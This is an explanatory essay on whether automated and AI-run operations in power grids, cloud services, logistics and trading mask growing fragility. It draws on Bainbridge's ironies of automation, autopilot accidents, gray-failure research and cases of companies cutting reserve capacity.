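# Can AI-Automated Operations Hide Growing Fragility in Critical Systems?

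## What would it mean for automation to hide fragility?

Critical systems are the services whose failure quickly harms large numbers of people, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. Things go wrong in them all the time, as when a generator trips, a server runs out of memory or a delivery arrives late. Most of these are routine faults, which are small, frequent failures or deviations that a system's builders expect it to survive. Control-room staff used to handle many of them by hand. Software, some of it AI, now corrects a large share, often before any customer notices.

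When software corrects small faults, a system's everyday record improves. But the people in charge also see fewer faults, so they may miss that equipment is wearing out or that reserves have shrunk. If they do, failures would become less frequent but larger.

### How software runs operations

An automated intervention is one action by software that corrects or works around a fault. Examples include restarting a program, moving work to a backup machine (a failover) and changing how much each power plant generates (a redispatch).

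The simplest automation follows fixed rules, such as restarting a server that stops answering. A feedback controller measives a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as cruise control does to hold a car's speed on a hill. Learned models get their behavior from past data instead of rules written by an engineer, and operations teams mostly use them for forecasting. AI agents, the newest kind, are language models that can use tools to investigate a problem, choose an action and carry it out. A script runs the same action every time, but Microsoft says its agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another.

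Real deployments mix these. A power grid has to match generation to consumption at every moment, and the Swiss grid operator, Swissgrid, buys "control energy" to close any gap. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes an AI tool that forecasts the gap, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while staff keep an overview. In cloud computing, Microsoft runs an agent that investigates and fixes faults in online services. In logistics, Walmart (2025) describes a system in Mexico called Self-Healing Inventory, which spots overstocks and reroutes the goods to stores that need them. The company says it has saved more than $55 million. Trading firms have used algorithms for decades, and The Full FX's *AI in Markets* reports that they now place AI models inside those systems, including ones that quote prices to clients.

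### How far AI advises and how far it acts

The best-documented tool that only advises is GridOptions, at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. GridOptions helps operators manage congestion, which occurs when lines would have to carry more power than they safely can. Operators can often relieve a line at no cost by changing how a substation connects its lines to one another, which sends the power along other routes. Choosing a change is difficult because there are so many possible combinations.

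*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software that searches through possible layouts for a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The software computes the power flows for every layout in scope through the next day, both with all equipment working and with any one element out of service. It drops the layouts that would overload equipment, then searches for good sequences of the rest, giving different weights to goals such as lighter loads or less switching. This produces 20 to 30 plans a day. Often a fairly simple plan cuts the load on congested lines by 10–20%.

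But operators must understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it, and a new set every evening could have overwhelmed them. The full search was also slow. The first deployment therefore checks a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. TenneT revises the list perhaps once a month, and a human chooses among the plans. The system is AI only in a loose sense, because it uses search and optimization, with machine learning listed only as a possible improvement. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found partly developed tools of this type in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, and judged the technology to be at an early stage.

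The GridOptions case does not generalize to all grids. The Swiss tool also began as decision support, and control-room staff were skeptical and hardly used it. According to Swissgrid (2026), the company brought in interns to help raise usage, then turned the tool into a fully automated autopilot between January and May 2025. Operators still check its results regularly, and the company plans further automation. Adoption is more cautious in the United States. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time.

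Cloud companies let customers choose whether an AI agent only recommends fixes or also carries them out. Microsoft's agent has a review mode, in which a person approves each proposed fix, and an autonomous mode, in which it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production (live services), yet its incident response plans default to autonomous. It also tells customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the types they consistently approve. This is sensible for common faults, but a month of approvals provides very little evidence about how the agent handles rare ones.

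Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the agent covered more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. The 50% figure is the vendor's own and an upper bound. It also doesn't measure the absorption rate, the share of faults that automation corrects before they affect users, because an incident resolved without an engineer may still have reached customers. Amazon's competing agent starts investigating as soon as an alarm sounds, without a human prompt (InfoQ, 2026), but according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, it then delivers a plan for fixing the problem.

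In finance, how much AI does without human supervision depends on the market. FMSB (2026), a standards body for wholesale markets, wrote in February that highly autonomous AI trading without human supervision is "not yet a reality in financial markets". Retail trading is moving faster. At least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. The official figures are older. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and about 2% were fully autonomous, mostly in low-stakes functions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Trading can still be highly automated where AI has little autonomy, because older algorithms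 place orders without a person approving each one.

### Reliability and fragility

Reliability is how rarely a system fails its users in ordinary conditions, and fragility is the chance and size of a large failure under stress. A system can become more reliable and more fragile at the same time.

Suppose a utility has 50 small outages a year, each causing 1,000 customer-hours of lost supply, and a large blackout every 20 years on average, causing 400,000. The small outages add up to 50,000 lost customer-hours a year, and the blackouts average 20,000. The utility then installs automation that prevents nine in ten small outages. Encouraged by the record, it trims its spare capacity, which is the generation, equipment and staff beyond what normal demand needs. Large blackouts now come every 10 years on average, and each causes 800,000 lost customer-hours.

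Small outages have fallen to 5,000 customer-hours a year, but blackouts have risen to 80,000. The total has risen from 70,000 to 85,000, even though the number of outages has dropped by about 90%. The new arrangement has severe tail risk, the risk from rare events large enough to dominate total harm. The increase in total harm would go unnoticed for some time. If the chance of a large blackout is 10% in any year, 59% of five-year periods contain none, and the record for those periods shows only a great improvement.

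These numbers are invented, and different ones could lead to the opposite conclusion. If large blackouts became twice as frequent but no bigger, they would cause 40,000 customer-hours of outages a year, and the total would fall to 45,000. Customers would be better off even though fragility had increased. Showing that automation hides fragility is therefore not enough to show that it does net harm.

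### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The concern is much older than AI in control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, explain that an "irony" here is a solution that makes a problem bigger.

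Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automation and takes control when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Before automation, Bainbridge notes, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.

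Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". By its own account, Swissgrid is in a partly similar position. It automated because the real-time problem exceeds human capacity for analysis, and its operators now check the results. But judging results afterwards is easier than verifying each decision live.

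Bainbridge observes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. For example, a controller might hold the water level steady in a tank with a slow leak. As the leak grows, the controller opens the inlet valve further, and the level gauge continues to read normal. When the valve can open no further, the level drops. Masking means keeping output normal in a way that hides the condition that needed correction. Here, the valve's position showed that the leak was growing, but nobody had a reason to look at it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements themselves and "fail obviously".

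Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from earlier studies of skill and attention. It does not compare accident rates before and after automation, and because it deals with operators, it offers little on companies cutting their reserves. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained. Bainbridge's paper is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but they still need testing against actual failures.

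### The claim in four links

Combining Bainbridge's point about masking with the worry about reserves gives a chain:

1. Automation absorbs routine faults.
2. Some underlying condition worsens, or some reserve shrinks.
3. The usual signals of this change disappear.
4. A later stress exceeds what is left.

The reserve can be physical, like spare generation, or human, like an operator's practice at manual control. Each step in the argument is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

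| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation absorbs routine faults | Logs show many corrections that users never noticed, and the faults return when the automation is off | Faults fell because the equipment got better, or users still notice most of them |
| A condition worsens or a reserve shrinks | Wear, stock levels or operator performance deteriorate after automation arrives, and more than at comparable sites without it | Reserves hold steady, or the decline began earlier for another reason |
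| The usual signals disappear | Alarms, complaints and outage counts stay flat while direct inspection finds the decline | Ordinary reports show the decline, and managers respond |
| A later stress exceeds what is left | Simulation shows that the system would have survived the same stress with its earlier reserve | The stress would have overwhelmed the earlier system too |

Signals can fail in less obvious ways than going silent. In a gray failure, for example, users experience a partial breakdown that the system's own health checks don't detect.

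Walmart illustrates how a single case usually supplies only part of the evidence. In an interview with Supply Chain Dive, an executive described systems that detect and correct problems without constant manual intervention, and forecasts good enough that safety stock need not sit in warehouses. The company therefore reports absorption and says it wants to hold less stock. It is unclear whether that stock was a useful reserve or waste, and the interview contains nothing about lost signals or a later shock that the missing stock would have cushioned.

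A rare large failure does not by itself prove any of the links. Large blackouts and market crashes happened before any of this software existed. Investigators will usually find a thin reserve or an ignored alarm after a disaster, but they would usually find one in a system that was running fine, too. Several quiet years don't disprove the links either, as the utility example shows. All four links must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has only a 24% chance.

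### What AI adds

None of these steps requires AI. A float and a valve are enough to hide the tank's leak. Operators lose practice, and managers can trim reserves after a good run, whatever kind of software they use. AI changes how strongly some steps lead to the next.

Speed is the least new feature of AI automation. Feedback controllers have long reacted faster than people can, and Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, assign millisecond balancing of electrical loads to full automation for that reason. AI speeds up diagnoses and decisions, which people used to make slowly enough for colleagues to object.

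Opacity can affect whether operators lose signals. An engineer can look up a fixed rule after it fires, but an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Older software may not always be easier to trace, though. Microsoft's agent can file a ticket with its evidence, the cause it found and the follow-up work, which is more than most restart scripts record. The ticket helps only if someone reads it and the stated cause is correct.

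Shared models raise the risk of common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one cause. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, points out that a compromised AI supply chain can expose otherwise unconnected organizations. The survey is about attacks, but an innocent error in a widely used model would spread the same way. Shared operating systems and suppliers created this kind of exposure long before AI did, so the difference is one of degree.

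The range of faults that automation can try to fix may matter most. A script handles the faults somebody anticipated. Microsoft's agent can run any command an engineer could type into Azure's command-line tool, so it can also try to fix faults nobody wrote a script for. That should raise the absorption rate, and some of the faults it absorbs would otherwise have taught an engineer something about the system. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI copes with the normal variation in its training data but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond it. If they are right, engineers will have to handle the cascading failures without having practiced on the ordinary faults.

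## How can a system look healthy while faults build up?

The usual signs of trouble, such as alarms and complaints, can disappear in two ways. Automation can cancel the effects of a growing fault until it can't correct any further, or a fault can hurt users in ways the system's health checks don't measure.

### Compensation and saturation

Suppose a feedback controller keeps a server room at 22°C by adjusting a fan's speed. With a clean filter, the fan runs at 40% of full speed. As dust builds up in the filter, the fan needs another 5 percentage points of speed each month to hold that temperature. A hot week takes 30 points more than a normal one, and the room warms by 0.2°C for every point the fan can't supply.

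| Month | Fan speed, normal week | Control range left | Temperature, normal week | Temperature, hot week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60 points | 22°C | 22°C |
| 4 | 60% | 40 points | 22°C | 22°C |
| 8 | 80% | 20 points | 22°C | 24°C |
| 12 | 100% | 0 points | 22°C | 28°C |
| 16 | 100% | 0 points | 26°C | 32°C |

In normal weeks the thermometer reads 22°C for a whole year, while the remaining control range falls from 60 points to zero. In month 12 the controller saturates, meaning it is already applying its largest possible correction, so any more dust makes the room hotter. But after month 6 the fan already can't cope with a hot week, and the temperature record doesn't show this if the weather stays mild.

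Let *d* be the correction the room needs and *m* the most the fan can supply. The temperature error is zero while *d* is no greater than *m*, and proportional to *d* − *m* after that, so you can't infer *d* from the temperature until the fan has no reserve left. Real controllers do leave a small error, but a better thermometer wouldn't help much. With an integral controller, a common design that keeps adjusting for as long as any error remains, a steadily growing fault pushes the temperature slightly off target. The size of that offset depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it has become. The fan's speed shows *d* directly, as the valve's position did in the leaking tank.

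### Two autopilots that ran out of range

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines produced more thrust on the left than on the right, so the plane tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots learn to correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use it. It could only turn the control wheel, which rolls the plane by moving panels on the wings, and it could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees.

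The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructs the accident from the flight recorder. At 10:12:30 the autopilot was holding the wheel 7 degrees to the left. One engine then failed completely, and about half a minute later the wheel was at 20 degrees. At 10:13:43 it reached the autopilot's limit of 22.9 degrees. Throughout, the plane stayed within about 3 degrees of level, and its heading changed by only 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Then, with the wheel still turned left, the plane began rolling right. It had banked 23 degrees by 10:14:33 and 64 degrees 17 seconds later, when the captain disconnected the autopilot. The plane rolled onto its back and fell almost 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes before the captain regained control. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

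The NTSB found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The captain was watching the falling airspeed with his hands off the wheel, and he did not routinely check the wheel's position. But the agency named his distraction and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The timeline supports both findings. Until 10:13:43, the attitude instruments showed almost nothing wrong. For most of the next 67 seconds they showed a growing bank, and the captain didn't look at them. Crews on two flights earlier that week had lost power on the same engine and restored it without incident, so masking alone did not make the accident inevitable.

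The aircraft still had plenty of control left. Its rudder was unused, and a pilot could turn the wheel much further than the autopilot could. The autopilot had reached its limit, and only the pilots could use the remaining control, but they did not know they needed to step in.

Ice caused a deadlier case in January 1997, when a Comair turboprop crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people aboard. Thin, rough ice on the wings was making the plane roll left. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*, the autopilot turned the wheel right to limit a left turn to 20 degrees of bank, but the bank grew to 45 degrees. The autopilot then disconnected itself, so the pilots lost its correction just as they had to take over. The wheel swung from right to left, and the bank steepened to 140 degrees.

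The NTSB's *Comair Findings* conclude that the autopilot was working normally. But it hid the danger from the pilots. If they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the extra force needed on the wheel and changed what they were doing. A cockpit warning when the plane first banked past the autopilot's limit might also have saved them. The NTSB put the main blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for inadequate standards on flight in icing.

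After the crash, the NTSB recommended that pilots of turboprop airliners turn the autopilot off in icing. The FAA advised this but did not require it. In 2009 ABC7 New York quoted an FAA spokeswoman who said that in some planes the autopilot may hold "a steadier speed and altitude than a pilot could". That is a fair point, because hand flying brings small errors on every flight, and the hidden danger is rare. AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009) describes a compromise for one turboprop, the MU-2. Its autopilot must disconnect before it reaches full nose-up trim, so that the pilot gets control before the plane stalls. This is close to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

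Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe a general pattern called decompensation, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. At first the system keeps up with the disturbances and results look normal. When it falls behind, the collapse seems sudden, even though its capacity had been draining for some time. The pattern is not limited to machines, and Woods and Branlat illustrate it with urban firefighting and crisis management. A fire commander who has sent out every crew may have the fire contained but have nobody left to send if it spreads to the next building.

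### Gray failure

In the fan and autopilot examples, output stays normal until the reserve is gone, but in a gray failure some users are already having problems while the system still looks healthy. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied such cases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and built a model with three roles. An observer checks the system's health by probing it or collecting reports. A reactor acts on the observer's findings, for example by restarting a server. Applications use the system, so their own requests show whether it works.

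A gray failure occurs when a system is unhealthy for at least one application but its monitoring reports it as healthy, a mismatch called differential observability. In one Azure case, a virtual machine had lost its network connection, so its owner could not log in. The health check ran on the same physical machine and never used the network, so it reported the virtual machine as healthy, and the component that responds to failures did nothing.

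The model gives four possible states:

| | All applications work | At least one application has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds no fault** | Healthy, or a latent defect | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds a fault** | Fault tolerance at work, or a false alarm | Open failure, such as a crash |

A latent defect is a flaw that does no visible harm until particular conditions trigger it. It can then develop into a more visible failure. For example, a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it, begins as a latent defect. It becomes a gray failure once some users notice slow responses, and ends as a crash that every monitor detects.

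Averages are a common reason a system looks healthy while part of it is failing. AWS's *Gray failures* gives an example in which three applications see response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, and an alarm sounds if the average passes 60. The first application then slows by 40%, to 70 milliseconds, which is possibly enough to make its requests time out. The average only rises to 59.66, so the alarm doesn't sound. With more applications in the average, one can slow even further unnoticed. If 100 equally busy applications each had a response time of 53 milliseconds, one of them could slow to about 750 before the average reached 60.

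Gray failures can also turn redundancy into a weakness. When a network switch crashes, its neighbors send traffic around it, so extra switches help. But when a switch drops packets at random, its neighbors still treat it as healthy and keep sending it traffic. A web search can send out so many requests that they cross every core switch, and the search has to wait for the slowest reply. Suppose each switch independently has a 1% chance of randomly dropping packets at any moment. With 4 core switches, at least one is slowing down searches about 4% of the time. With 16, this rises to about 15%.

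It is hard to say how common gray failures are. Huang and colleagues say gray failures caused most of the service incidents they had seen in Azure, but this is based on their experience as engineers, not a count. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that kept running far below its expected speed. Case collections like this show that partial failures happen, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because they leave out both clean crashes and slow hardware that nobody noticed.

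### How Azure's repairs spread a storage fault

The Azure storage service keeps copies of data on several servers, and a manager program decides which servers receive new data. In one incident it worked against itself:

1. One server ran low on free blocks, the units of space it needed for new data. Because of a bug, the manager did not detect this and rated the server healthy.
2. The manager sent the server more data to write, and the server crashed.
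3. The manager noticed the crash, and the server rebooted. It came back with as little free space as before, and the manager rated it healthy again.
4. The crashes and reboots repeated until the manager classed the server as broken and removed it.
5. The service then made new copies of the removed server's data on the remaining servers, which used up their free space.
6. More servers ran low and failed in the same way.

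*Gray failure* (2017), a summary of the research, describes repeated crashes and reboots that ended in a "catastrophic cascading failure". Rebooting was a reasonable response to a crash, but each reboot cleared the only symptom the manager could detect and left the cause in place.

The last two steps depend on spare capacity. If ten servers are each 90% full and one goes out of service, the other nine must absorb its data and end up completely full. If they started at 70%, they would end up at about 78% and the problem would stop there. The same repair can therefore be harmless or disastrous depending on spare capacity, which the manager was failing to track. The case also shows that the later stress in the four-link chain, the one that exceeds what is left, can come from the automated intervention itself.

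### Heartbeats from a frozen service

ZooKeeper is open-source software that helps groups of servers coordinate, for instance by agreeing on which one is in charge. One ZooKeeper server acts as leader and processes all changes to the data. The leader and its followers exchange heartbeats, short regular messages that show they are running. If the leader's heartbeats stop, the followers elect a new leader.

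*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes an incident in which users could not write any data although the heartbeats continued. A brief network problem had left one of the leader's threads (tasks that a program runs side by side) stuck while sending data. That thread held a lock on the data, so writes had to wait. The heartbeat thread did not need the lock, so it kept running, and the followers had no reason to elect a new leader. The leader also still answered the status query "ruok" with "imok", according to *Gray Failure* (Huang and Li, 2024), a later talk with the same title as the 2017 work.

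Heartbeats detect crashes well because a crash stops every thread at once, but they are a poor test for a program in which one thread can fail while the others keep running. Huang and Li give an example of a process with 233 live threads.

Other parts of the system did have evidence of the fault. A database that relied on ZooKeeper was getting timeouts and building up a backlog, and followers that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors. But programmers usually write components to handle such errors, by retrying or using a saved result, rather than report them. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the principle of good software design that each component should deal with its own problems and hide the details from the rest. Components may write errors to a log, but engineers normally combine the logs only when they investigate afterwards.

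### Panorama

The researchers' solution is Panorama, a tool that makes components observe one another. It scans a program's source code for places where one component calls another and inserts a few lines of code there. When a call fails, the component handles the error as before and also reports which component failed and what it was doing at the time. Panorama shares these reports among the components that interact with the suspected one. It then goes by the majority of reports, so that one faulty observer cannot cause a healthy component to be judged faulty.

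An early version of Panorama missed a different ZooKeeper fault. A thread that processed requests had died, but other threads kept adding requests to its queue. Each request appeared to succeed because the queue accepted it, and the queue had room for about two billion. A buffer this large can hide a dead component for a very long time. Panorama now marks such a request as pending until there is evidence that the work was done, and treats too many pending requests as a sign of failure.

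Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 real gray failures from four widely used systems on a cluster of 20 machines. Panorama detected each of them in under 7 seconds. The existing detectors caught only one within 300 seconds, after 86 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors Panorama, since a gray failure is by definition one that the usual detector misses. The false alarm results are more informative. In 25 hours of normal running, Panorama issued 797,219 verdicts. Of these, 705 were "unhealthy", and all 705 came in the first 22 seconds, while the system was starting up.

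Panorama slowed the four systems by less than 3%, although without optimization the slowdown could reach 18%. Preparing the most demanding system took one researcher about a day and a half. But the majority view fails when many observers go wrong together. In one test, many followers were overloaded, and Panorama wrongly classed the leader as unhealthy. The 2018 version only detected failures, but if someone connected it to automatic restarts, a mistake like that could take down a working leader.

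### Isn't masking the point of fault tolerance?

An engineer could object that all this describes fault tolerance working as intended, and that customers don't want to hear about every failed disk. Even Huang and colleagues (2017) say that the effort put into fault tolerance has largely paid off, since systems detect, tolerate and repair many faults every day and have few global outages.

The objection is right about hiding faults from users. In the table of four states, successful fault tolerance is the case where every application works and the observer knows about the fault, so engineers can replace the disk. Masking becomes dangerous when it also hides the fault from the engineers.

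Automatic retries can hide a worsening fault. Suppose a program tries each request up to three times, and each attempt independently fails 1% of the time. A user sees a failure only if all three attempts fail, which happens once in a million requests. If the failure rate per attempt rises to 10%, users see one failure in a thousand requests, which still meets a 99.9% success target. But retries rise from about 1 to 11 per 100 requests, so an engineer who tracks them would see a serious problem that might go unnoticed if they tracked only user-visible failures.

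If a system reports every masked fault, staff get thousands of trivial alerts and stop reading them. One reader of *Gray failure* suggested in a comment that operators instead monitor the rate at which the system handles faults. Counting retries, restarts or failovers per hour would work for the Azure server, which kept rebooting, but would not have caught the frozen ZooKeeper leader, because no recovery took place. Operators could track a controller's remaining range in the same way.

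A measurement also helps only if someone looks at it. The crew of the China Airlines flight could have seen the control wheel turn nearly 23 degrees, but none of them was watching it.

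## Does reliable automation lead operators to cut spare capacity?

Faults can use up a system's spare capacity, and managers can also cut it on purpose. Spare capacity costs money every day but is needed only on the rare day when something large breaks. The cost of idle servers and full warehouses appears in every budget, and after a few quiet years a manager may find no recent occasion when anyone needed them. Automation that fixes faults early makes those occasions even rarer.

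Cutting spare capacity may be the right decision. A unit of reserve is worth keeping if the losses it prevents in an average year exceed its yearly cost, and automation can reduce those losses. But it is hard to know how much reserve to cut.

### Ten servers, nine or eight

Suppose a service needs 7 servers and runs 10. Each server is down 2% of the time, independently of the others, and the service is overloaded when 4 or more are down. The chance of this at any moment is the sum, for *k* from 4 to 10, of C(10, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* servers from 10. This comes to about 0.00003, or 16 minutes a year.

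Automation then cuts each server's downtime to 0.2%, and the company considers shrinking the fleet. The last column of the table adds a shared fault, such as a bad software update, that takes down three servers at once 0.01% of the time.

| Servers | Downtime of each | Chance of overload, independent faults | Overload per year, independent faults | Overload per year, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
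| 10 | 2% | 0.00003 | 16 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.000000003 | 0.1 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.0000007 | 21 seconds | 53 minutes |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.00011 | 58 minutes | 111 minutes |

If faults are independent, removing one server is a good decision. The tenth server prevented about five hours of overload a year before the automation but prevents only 21 seconds a year after it, and the smaller fleet is still far safer than the original one. Removing two servers, however, makes overload about 3.6 times as likely as it was before the automation, even though each server now fails a tenth as often.

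When the shared fault is included, removing even one server is a mistake. The automation makes individual failures rarer but does nothing about the bad update, and a fleet of nine can't carry the load after losing three servers. The tenth server therefore prevents 52 minutes of overload a year, almost all of it caused by the bad update, which would not appear in the ordinary repair record.

### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

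The example doesn't show why a company would cut too much spare capacity. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that organizations move toward accidents through ordinary decisions. He described their daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: financial failure, a workload that staff find unacceptable, and the limit of safe operation.

People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers reward the cheaper ones and staff prefer the easier ones, so the work gradually moves toward the safety limit. Safety campaigns counter this, but Rasmussen thought they help only while someone keeps them going.

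Redundancy makes this drift harder to notice, because one of several layers of protection can lapse without any visible effect. Whether one department's saving is safe also depends on what other departments have already given up. Rasmussen's example is the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Before it, people in different parts of the shipping company had each been trying to cut costs in their own area.

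The server table shows the same interaction. Removing the tenth server, on its own, leaves 21 seconds of overload a year. Putting all the servers on one update system creates the shared fault and, on its own, leaves 44 seconds. If different teams make these changes, each can show that its own change is nearly harmless, but together the changes produce 53 minutes of overload a year.

Rasmussen based this account largely on investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it can't show how often drift ends in disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation assumes the pressures that cause the drift, so it shows only that the account is coherent.

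### A blackout model in which upgrades follow failures

Research on power grids has a more precise version of the idea. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe a simulation called OPA, which combines blackouts lasting hours with changes to the grid over years. Each round has four steps:

1. Some power lines fail at random.
2. The model adjusts the power plants' output to supply customers through the remaining lines, and cuts customers off only where it must.
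3. Any line that becomes overloaded may fail too, with a fixed probability. The model repeats the adjustment until no more lines fail.
4. Demand grows slightly. If there was a blackout, the lines involved in it get a little more capacity.

When the simulated grid has plenty of spare capacity, it has few blackouts and therefore few upgrades, so growing demand uses up the margin. Blackouts then become more common and lead to upgrades that restore some of it. The load on the average line settles at about 70% of capacity without any planner choosing that figure.

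Near this balance, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a blackout of size *s* is proportional to *s*^(−*a*). Real blackouts in several countries show a similar pattern. In Sweden, for example, *a* is about 1.6. At that value, blackouts of 2 to 4 units are about two-thirds as common as those of 1 to 2 units, but cause about 1.3 times as much total loss. The same ratios hold for each further doubling in size, up to the largest blackout the grid can have, so large blackouts cause most of the harm.

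Dobson and colleagues then simulated better day-to-day operation on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. Whenever fewer than 10 lines were overloaded, they stopped the overloads from causing further failures. TenneT's GridOptions tool is also meant to relieve overloaded lines. Small blackouts became less common, as expected, but large ones became more common once the grid had settled into its new balance. This is probably because lines in the model are upgraded only after blackouts, so preventing small blackouts also prevents the upgrades that would have followed.

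It is unclear how well this describes real grids. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested the model on a detailed representation of the western North American grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. However, a model can reproduce the mix of blackout sizes without capturing what causes it. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) notes a lack of statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves this way, and cites a rival theory in which blackout sizes follow from how unevenly demand is distributed. Dobson and colleagues themselves call it an open question how close real grids are to the model's balance.

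The result also depends on when utilities invest. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) used a related model and found that proactive maintenance suppressed large blackouts. Real engineers do some of this. Dobson and colleagues say engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less intensely than to real ones. Preventing small outages is therefore most dangerous where upgrades are funded mainly in response to outages.

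### Uber's million cores

The best measurements of actual cuts come from cloud computing. Uber used to run its services in two regions, each with enough servers to carry all the company's traffic if the other failed. According to *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026), four years of records showed that one region had to take over at peak load for less than 20 hours a year, and the company concluded that a full duplicate was wasteful. Within 11 months it had cut 1.025 million of its roughly 4 million processor cores, and average processor use had risen from 20% to 31%.

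Managers justified this large, measured cut by pointing to a record of few problems. The case only partly supports the claim about automation, because Bansal and colleagues don't say that automation had kept problems rare.

Uber also replaced some of the idle reserve with a procedure. Less important services now run on machines set aside for critical ones. When a region fails at peak load, software shuts those services down to make room, then restarts many of them on machines normally used for less urgent work, such as data analysis. This is safe only if critical services keep working without the less important ones. Uber's tools found 4,155 cases where a service would have failed because a less important one was missing. Such dependencies had caused outages even when the company had twice the servers it needed, so fixing them made the system safer even as Uber cut spare capacity.

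In January 2026, one of Uber's regions took over for about 17 hours. The replacement capacity was ready in about eight minutes, and availability for core trips in Uber's top 100 cities stayed at 99.97%. This event and 43 practice runs in live operation are good evidence that Uber can still survive the loss of a region. They don't show what would happen if losing a region also disabled the software that moves the services.

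The last resort is to rent machines from cloud providers. Uber found that these providers cannot guarantee capacity on this scale at short notice and are reluctant to keep many machines idle, because they also want high utilization. If many companies plan to rent instead of keeping their own reserves, they may all be relying on the same spare machines.

### Oversubscribed servers

Cloud operators also save capacity through oversubscription: they promise users more than the machines can supply, because users rarely all need it at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that about 90% of the isolated environments in which DeepSeek trains AI agents use, on average, at most 5% of the processor capacity requested for them.

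The strongest evidence that oversubscription can be safe is a month-long trial on 24,000 machines at Google (Bashir, 2021). Half the machines used Google's established rule for guessing how much of the promised capacity users would need, and the other half used a statistical forecast of each machine's peak load, based on recent use. The established rule freed a little over 10% extra usable capacity and the forecast freed more than 16%, which let Google buy fewer machines in future. The forecast also improved service, cutting the 90th-percentile wait for a processor by 5%, because it spread work more evenly and the busiest machines were less busy.

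But the forecast used only the last 10 hours of each task's history, and the trial lasted a month. A surge that affects the whole fleet once in several years would probably appear in neither. Google still has plenty of spare capacity, though. *Affinity Tailor* (Ng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Google's fleet typically runs below 50% utilization, even though the company now uses machine-learning models to help decide how far to overcommit its machines.

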